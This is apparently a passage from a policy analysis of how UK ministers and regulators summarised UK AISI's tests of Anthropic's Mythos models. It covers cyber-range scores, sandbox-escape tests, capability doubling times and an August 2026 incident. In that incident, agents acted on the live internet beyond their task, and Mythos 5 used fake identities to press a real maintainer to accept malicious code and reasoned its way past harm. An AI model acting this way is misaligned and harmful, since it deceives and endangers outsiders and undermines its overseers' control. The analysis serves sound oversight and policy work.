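Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, makes that very unlikely. It is dated 7 April, the day of the announcement. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, and reported hacking results that unnamed testers had obtained with a pre-release version. Those results closely match UK AISI's. In both accounts, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it failed a simulation involving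 industrial equipment. In May, UK AISI described its April summary as an account of "pre-deployment testing". Narayan later told the Commons that the institute had engaged with Anthropic before the company deployed Mythos, according to Westminster Brief's copy of Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

UK AISI therefore almost certainly had the model before 7 April, though no public document gives the date it got access. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on 24 February, so outside testers probably had six weeks at most to test it.

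Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of the model's hacking abilities. The company gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use.

The system card and UK AISI's summary differ in two respects. Anthropic reported that the corporate network attack would take an expert "over 10 hours", while UK AISI estimated 20 hours, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also reported tests of whether the model could break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The model was very good at escaping through known weaknesses and configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. UK AISI's summary does not mention these tests, so if UK AISI was the unnamed tester, it left out one of its own findings.

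### What the tests found

UK AISI used two kinds of hacking test, the simpler of which was a set of flag challenges like those of 2024. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. This figure is an average over five runs, so it estimates success on a single attempt, unlike the Pass@10 scores of 2024. UK AISI did not state how many expert challenges it used, so readers can't calculate the standard error from the text.

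The other kind of test was a cyber range, a practice network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

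Ten attempts are too few to pin down the success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range for a small sample. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* at 0.3 and *n* at 10, the range for the true rate on this network is about 11% to 60%. The earlier range of 7% to 65% for the invented Model X comes from a more conservative method.

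The number of complete runs is also weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the models were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, all three would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Wilson interval 31% to 83%). That interval overlaps considerably with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. That makes a real improvement more plausible.

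In April the model had failed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. UK AISI warned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack the machinery, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

UK AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, vulnerable and weakly defended company systems once someone had got it into the network. The institute could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the ranges had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real companies often have, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a higher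 limit would probably have raised its scores.

### From "a step up" to "incrementally more capable"

The table compares the three British documents.

| | UK AISI's web summary, 13 April | Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | Black, 21 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the advance | "a step up over previous frontier models" | "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model assessed before | "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model assessed before |
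| 73% on expert challenges | Yes | No | No |
| 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | Yes | No | No |
| The model started with access to the network | Yes | No | No |
| The practice networks had no active defenders | Yes | No | No |
| UK AISI cannot say whether well-defended systems would fall | Yes | No | No |
| A larger token budget would probably raise the scores | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic had not released the model to the public | No | No | No |
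| Pace of progress | "already rapidly improving" | Doubling every four months, compared with eight before | A "rapidly accelerating trend" |
| Main advice | Security basics | Attention from the board, security basics, NCSC services | The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework and other NCSC advice |

Kendall and Jarvis's phrase "substantially more capable" is stronger than "a step up", but it has some support in the web summary. UK AISI opened the summary by reporting "continued improvement" on the flag challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. In the system card, Anthropic called the outside results "a significant step-up". "Substantially" is fair if Kendall and Jarvis meant the simulated attacks.

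"Incrementally" is harder to explain. Black attributed it to UK AISI, which did not use the word in its summary. Black may have been loosely paraphrasing "continued improvement", or may have meant only that the model added to what earlier ones could do. Most readers would take it to mean a small improvement, which does not fit well with Black's next sentence, where the result marks "a clear escalation in capability". Black's comparison with "any it has previously assessed" is much closer to the ministers' letter than to UK AISI's page, so Black may have started from the ministers' sentence and changed the adverb.

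Within a week, a company that received both letters would have read in one that the institute had found a substantial advance, and in the other that it had found an incremental one. Black's letter linked to UK AISI's summary, so a confused recipient could check it. The change doesn't fit what researchers found in health news, where claims usually became stronger as they were passed on.

Kendall and Jarvis left out UK AISI's main caveat, which was that the test network was undefended and the institute didn't know how the model would do against good defences. They came closest with a general remark that attackers "go where defences are weakest". They also told readers that the institute gave the government an "independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities", which would encourage a reader to rely on the finding without suggesting that it had limits.

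The caveat was also missing from Ofcom's letter, where it would have been more useful. Many operators of essential services probably have better defences than a small company. They needed to know whether Mythos Preview could beat such defences, and UK AISI had explicitly written that it could not say.

None of the three documents mentions that Anthropic had kept the model from the public. UK AISI may have thought this was already well known, and it expected other developers to produce similar models. But a business leader who had not followed the news could have concluded from the ministers' letter that criminals already had access to Mythos. The day after the letter, the trade body techUK published *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), which described new models that might find vulnerable defences "at unprecedented speeds". UK AISI had estimated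 how long the simulated attack would take a person, but its summary did not report how long the model took.

### What doubles, and how fast

Kendall and Jarvis also reported that UK AISI assessed "frontier model capabilities" to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The web summary of 13 April contains no doubling time. UK AISI explained its estimates in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, about a month after business leaders read the figure.

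The institute measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time, such as 80%. It fits a curve to the results of the best models over time. The doubling time is how long the curve takes to double. For example, UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to tasks similar to the institute's own, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

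The table compares the ministers' figure with other estimates. Its information on the work of Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) over a year.

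| Estimate | What it covers | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Its own hacking tasks | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Its own hacking tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Its own hacking tests, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| UK AISI, from METR's data | Software tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview | 7.2-fold, or 8-fold |
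| Kendall and Jarvis | "Frontier model capabilities" | Not stated | 4 months | 8-fold |

The ministers' phrase is much broader than any of the measurements. UK AISI's estimates come from what it calls its "narrow cyber suite", whose tasks test only some of the skills a real attack needs. The sentence before the ministers' claim is about hacking, so an attentive reader might guess that the figure is too. But someone who copied only the sentence with the figure into a board paper would be reporting that AI in general doubles in ability every four months.

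UK AISI had itself begun to loosen the wording in the executive summary of its December 2025 trends report. It wrote that "performance in some areas" was doubling every eight months, and only afterwards specified that it meant the length of hacking tasks. A model that can handle two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks will not necessarily break into twice as many companies, so a doubling of task length is not a doubling of performance in the everyday sense.

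The comparison with eight months is also misleading, because the two estimates cover different periods. The eight-month estimate in the trends report describes a rise that began in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Readers would probably assume that progress had recently become twice as fast, when most of the faster progress had already happened by November 2025 and the later change was partly in UK AISI's estimate of it. The institute had also called eight months an upper bound. The acceleration is probably real, since Lyptus Research found a similar difference between periods, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

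The methods may have changed too. The published chart behind the eight-month figure relied on experts' estimates of how long tasks take. By May UK AISI had timed people on more than a third of its tasks, though very few on the longest ones. It has not published a calculation that applies one method to both periods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the models.

### Where "four months" came from

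Neither the web summary nor the May post contains a four-month estimate for hacking tasks. There are at least three possible explanations.

Somebody may have shortened 4.7 months to four, although it rounds to five, the figure that CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, later reported. UK AISI found that leaving any one model out of the calculation gave results between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so an official might have thought four was close enough.

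UK AISI may have given ministers a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview. The model did much better than the earlier trend predicted, so including it would have shortened the doubling time. A newer estimate would fit the ministers' letter, which mentions the Mythos test in the sentence before the figure, and would explain why they attributed the figure to the institute.

The number may instead have come from software tasks. UK AISI's calculation from METR's data gives exactly four months when it includes Mythos Preview. It published that calculation only in May, in a footnote, but its staff could have done it earlier. If this was the source, Kendall and Jarvis presented a result about software engineering as evidence about hacking.

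An unpublished estimate seems the most likely of these, but no public document confirms it. The web page for the Kendall and Jarvis letter lists only one change, on 22 April, when officials added guidance to the cover page.

Four months may still prove more accurate than 4.7. In May UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded its earlier trends, but it thought it unclear whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview had succeeded every time on the suite's six longest tasks, so the institute had no tasks hard enough to show where the model would start to fail. So ministers gave business leaders a firmer figure in April than UK AISI was prepared to publish a month later.

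The difference between the estimates matters for planning. If a model can now complete 16-minute hacking tasks, its successors in a year would manage tasks of about 45 minutes with a doubling time of eight months, 94 minutes with 4.7 months, and just over two hours with four months. They would reach a full eight-hour working day after 39, 23 or 20 months respectively. Over one or two years, moving from eight months to 4.7 therefore changes a plan much more than moving from 4.7 to four. The ministers' choice of number was a smaller problem than their failure to explain what it measured.

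All these projections assume that the trend continues, and UK AISI stated that its curve was "not a future prediction". Similar phrases about pace can also describe different things. In May the institute wrote that the length of tasks had doubled "on the order of months, not years". In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), which represent Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, predicted that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies may not have taken the phrase from UK AISI, but someone who had read both could easily confuse the doubling time with the time left before that transformation.

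### Did the missing caveats matter?

The best defence of the ministers' letter is that the caveats would not have changed its advice. Kendall and Jarvis asked business leaders to discuss cyber security at board level, sign up for free NCSC warnings and get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers common weaknesses such as outdated software. They wrote that these were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". A minister similarly told the House of Lords in June that many basic protections would make the new models less effective.

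The argument works for a small company. Suppose, with invented figures, that basic security costs £2,000 a year. The company has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost it £100,000, and basic security would prevent half of such attacks. The expected saving is £5,000 a year, so the company should pay for basic security even if AI changes nothing. If AI raises the chance of an attack to 30%, the expected saving rises to £15,000 and the decision is the same. The company doesn't need to know whether Mythos Preview succeeds in 11% or 60% of attempts to make that decision.

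Ministers could reasonably leave the token budget, the number of attempts and the exact doubling time out of their letter to small companies if the test, as in the briefing on Model X, is whether readers would act differently. A two-page letter explaining all three would probably have persuaded fewer people to update their software.

But the caveat about defences would have strengthened the letter. UK AISI had shown that the model could take over a weakly defended network and had not shown that it could take over a well-defended one. That is a good reason to improve weak defences. Without the caveat, a reader could conclude that the new models can break into anything, in which case a basic security certificate might seem pointless. The ministers could have written:

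> In tests, Mythos took full control of a small, undefended practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. We do not yet know whether it could do the same to a well-defended one, so basic security is worth paying for now.

This is about as long as the ministers' two sentences on doubling, and it would have given business leaders a reason for the advice that followed.

The defence also works only for readers who have not yet done the basics. Suppose a larger company has done them and is considering round-the-clock monitoring for £500,000 a year. A successful attack would cost it £10 million, so monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of one by more than five percentage points. Monitoring might lower that chance by one point, worth £100,000 a year, if the new models can't get past the company's existing defences, and by ten points, worth £1 million a year, if they can. The right choice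 therefore depends on whether the models can get past such defences, which UK AISI said it did not know. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) advised in May that companies must weigh the cost of extra security against its benefits and so need a "clear-eyed understanding" of the threat.

Many of Ofcom's readers were probably in that position. Black asked them to assess the risks from advanced AI models and take "appropriate mitigating action" in line with their legal duties, and said Ofcom would follow up. An operator can't easily judge what is appropriate from the words "incrementally more capable". An operator that also had industrial equipment might have wanted to know about the failure on Cooling Tower and UK AISI's warning that it proved little.

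### Decisions that needed the caveats

The government also faced larger decisions than whether to recommend software updates. In late April Jarvis asked AI companies to help build national defences that could find and fix weaknesses without human help, according to Health Tech World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026). He called this a "generational endeavour". DSIT's May newsletter (2026) listed £90 million of new funding for cyber resilience and a pledge for companies to sign. No public evidence shows that the Mythos result or the doubling time influenced either decision. But anyone deciding how much to spend, and how soon, would want to know whether hacking ability was likely to grow threefold or eightfold in a year, and whether the risk was to well-defended public services or mainly to poorly protected companies.

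The pace matters even more for new laws because they take so long. When an MP asked whether the government would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because of models such as Mythos, Narayan replied that it would keep the matter under review. He promised amendments in October. If a law takes two years to have an effect, task length would grow 64-fold in that time if it doubled every four months, but only eightfold if it doubled every eight. A minister who had only the larger figure might favour broad powers that can cope with unforeseen abilities, while one who had only the smaller figure might accept a list of specific duties.

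The caveats would matter most in a decision to hold back a model. In June a member of the House of Lords called for UK AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. To use such a power fairly, officials would need to know whether a model can defeat competent defenders, whether it does much better than models criminals already have, and who would get access. In April UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could defeat competent defenders. The model probably did do better than those criminals already had, and Anthropic was already limiting access to selected partners. Readers of Kendall and Jarvis's letter could not have learned from it about UK AISI's uncertainty or the limits on access.

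Some caveats would also have misled people who relied on them for too long. In April an official could have reassured the operator of an industrial plant that Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower. By May a newer version of the model had completed it under the same public name, so the operator would have had no obvious reason to look for a new result. UK AISI itself noted that its estimates can change with later versions of a model, even without a new release. Ministers could fairly argue that when models improve this quickly, a warning that is too strong in April may be about right by the summer.

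That argument supports urgency, but an urgent letter could still have included what UK AISI did not know. The institute planned to test models against networks with monitoring and active defenders. If the ministers had said in April that it had not yet done so, business leaders would have known to look for those results and that they could change the advice.

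## The August 2026 testing incident and the minister's account of it

The scores behind the ministers' letter of April 2026 measured what a model could do when testers asked it to. In August, UK AISI published findings about what AI agents had done during a test without being asked. An official can copy a score, but a summary of behaviour has to convey how often it happened, how serious it was, what the test conditions were and why the model acted as it did. The reason is the hardest to convey, because nobody can observe it directly and everyday words such as "deliberate" imply things about what the model knew.

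### What UK AISI reported

UK AISI published its *Incident Report* as a web page on 4 August, supported by a longer technical report. In late July the institute had run hacking challenges 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

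The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking requests. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also caused them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That may have led them to act outside the task, but some agents did so even with the right instructions.

UK AISI asked readers to treat the incident with "caution and nuance". It had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

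### Narayan's statement, sentence by sentence

The next day Narayan, the AI minister, gave a statement to The Indian Express. The table compares its main claims with UK AISI's web page.

| Narayan's claim | What UK AISI reported | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| It happened in routine cybersecurity testing | A routine evaluation, with internet access and some safeguards off | Yes, but Narayan left out the conditions |
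| "Two leading frontier AI models" acted | 17 actions by one model, two by the other | Yes, but the split was very uneven |
| The actions were "deliberate, deceptive" | Fake identities and pressure on real people, with doubt about what the agent understood | "Deceptive" for Mythos 5; "deliberate" in one sense only |
| Nobody had asked for them, and the models were trying to complete a task | The same | Yes |
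| "The actions failed" | The most serious attempts failed; some actions had a limited real-world effect | Mostly |
| UK AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly" | It ended the runs within about an hour of discovery, after up to three days of activity | Only from the time of the alert |
| The tested versions are not available to the general public | The tested configurations are not commercially available | Yes |
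| Finding such behaviour is what UK AISI is for | The same, though it had not anticipated behaviour this severe | Partly |

Outsiders can't tell whether Narayan, a press officer or the institute chose these words, and the newspaper may have quoted only part of what he sent.

Narayan gave no rate, so a reader could think that the models did this every time, or only once. Adding "in 10 of 122 runs" would have prevented that. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), a short article for general readers, included both the rate and the test conditions.

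The 8% figure would also have needed an explanation, because it combines models that misbehaved at very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. If the ten runs with misbehavior had been randomly distributed among the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

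That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, so problems in one run could spread to the next. An official would also be wrong to write of "19 attacks", because most of the 19 actions came from one long episode.

Narayan mentioned the two models equally, which hides all this. A minister deciding which developer to call first would want to know that one of them accounted for nine of the ten runs. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, Narayan named neither company, perhaps because UK AISI depends on the goodwill of both for access. He was right not to treat this as one model's problem, but the two models' results were far from equal. In a later set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%.

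UK AISI wrote that the most serious attempts failed. But messages did reach real people, and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, had to help clear up what the agents left behind. The institute admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, the institute wrote that no harm had resulted "to the best of our knowledge". By 23 October, UK AISI (2026) was writing that "no real-world harm was caused", without that caveat. Nearly three more months of investigation may justify the firmer wording, but caveats also usually disappear through this kind of rewording.

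The claim about availability is accurate, but it doesn't show that publicly available models behave differently. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The public had no access to either model with its hacking filters off. Those filters exist mainly to stop people misusing a model, and the August findings don't show whether they would stop an agent that goes beyond its task on its own. UK AISI claimed only that there was "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing.

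### Did the models act deliberately?

The word "deliberate" fits the most serious case in the sense of planned rather than accidental. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, and the agent changed its approach after someone publicly challenged its code.

But calling a deception deliberate usually implies that the deceiver knows there is a real person to deceive. UK AISI had not established this, and wrote that it could not be certain "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In written reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise.

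The evidence for "deceptive" also differs between the two models. *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as leaving the test environment and doing things beyond the exercise. According to iTnews, the model also got past checks meant to keep out automated programs. That is arguably deceptive, but it isn't the same as inventing people to pressure somebody. Narayan's sentence attributes the same conduct to both models.

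The Decoder made the opposite mistake when it summarised UK AISI as saying that the deception "wasn't intentional". The institute had written that the agent "was never instructed to deceive" and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, but a by-product can still be planned in detail. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) avoided both errors by quoting the institute's doubt about what the agent understood. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the label "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way that nobody wanted. The label makes no claim about malice, but it still compares the agent to something with a mind.

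In a 2025 report quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI had itself criticised research on AI "scheming" for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and offering interpretations that were often "exaggerated or unwarranted". The July incident was close to an anecdote when Narayan described it, because the evidence was one long episode and a few related ones, with no controlled comparison to explain them.

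The controlled comparison came in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 statements to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it separately whether continuing would cause harm. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but in the simulation it still continued the attack in every sample with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

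Mythos 5 often justified its actions by arguing that the maintainer was simulated, but the researchers judged its arguments invalid. Every invalid argument they found supported continuing the task. They called this evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. They cautioned that their evidence on causes was indirect, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions and they knew little about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.

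Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original record. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The behaviour was therefore not a rare chance event, at least from that point onwards.

These results make both "deliberate" and "not intentional" look too simple. Mythos 5 can correctly answer a question about harm and still act as if the answer were different. Short accounts also had trouble describing this accurately. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that the model agreed an attack would be harmful "and subsequently proceeded", but the researchers asked their questions in separate runs, so the model didn't answer and then attack. Kumari applied a finding from the simulations to the July test itself, writing that the model had continued there despite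 recognising possible harm to a real person.

A briefing can avoid most of this by describing what the model did and what information it had. "In later simulations, Mythos 5 continued the attack even after we told it that the target was a real person" is short and alarming enough, and it leaves the model's state of mind open. An official can add an explanation in a separate sentence, with a confidence rating.

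### When the institute reports on its own failure

UK AISI described its own mistakes fairly openly, as well as the models' behaviour. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. A general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began. By then, with the test still running, a member of the public had challenged the agent's code and the agent had responded.

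The institute also wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That description flatters the institute, which had designed the exercise to compare two practice networks, not to look for deception. Narayan repeated the line in nearly the same words but included none of the institute's admissions. His statement therefore reported the finding about the models and omitted the lapse in containment.

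Willison's summary was that UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the testers, whereas Narayan had put it all on the models. Anthropic, according to Gökmen, stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions" of the test. Each description has some basis. The open internet connection explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but it doesn't explain why one of them invented people to deceive a maintainer. Testers are still responsible for containing a model, however badly it behaves.

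Ministers need to know how the models behaved to decide what to ask of developers and whether to warn companies that leave AI agents to work unsupervised. They also need to know about the lapse to decide whether UK AISI should resume its riskiest tests and who should check its precautions. A minister who hears only about the models may conclude that the institute needs more money and freedom, while one who hears only about the lapse may think that closing the internet connection solved the problem.

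The usual route for advice, through the Strategy team, is a poor fit here because the team also has to win political support for UK AISI and would be asking its own minister to think less of the institute. It would be better for the institute to write about the models and for outside security officials to write about the lapse. In October UK AISI published separate accounts of its new security measures and of the model's behaviour, but it wrote both itself.

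A public statement could still cover both. The following invented example uses only information that UK AISI and Anthropic have published, and is slightly shorter than the words The Indian Express quoted from Narayan.

> In late July, AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 hacking tests at UK AISI. Nine of those tests involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project. People outside the institute spotted the attempt, and we have found no harm so far. We do not yet know whether the model took its targets to be real. UK AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off some safeguards and failed to watch the tests closely enough. It stopped them within about an hour of finding the problem.

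Narayan may have had reasons to avoid such a statement. Admitting the lapse invites questions about liability, and naming Anthropic's larger share could damage relations with a company whose models UK AISI wants to test. But the institute had published all of this the day before, except the exact number of Mythos 5 runs, which readers could work out from its figures.

In August UK AISI planned an independent review by the research non-profit METR, and in October Järviniemi and colleagues reported that the institute was sharing the transcripts with METR. The institute has also been searching its older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by early August, according to iTnews. If the institute finds earlier cases that nobody noticed, Narayan's assurance that UK AISI "caught it" will need a correction.
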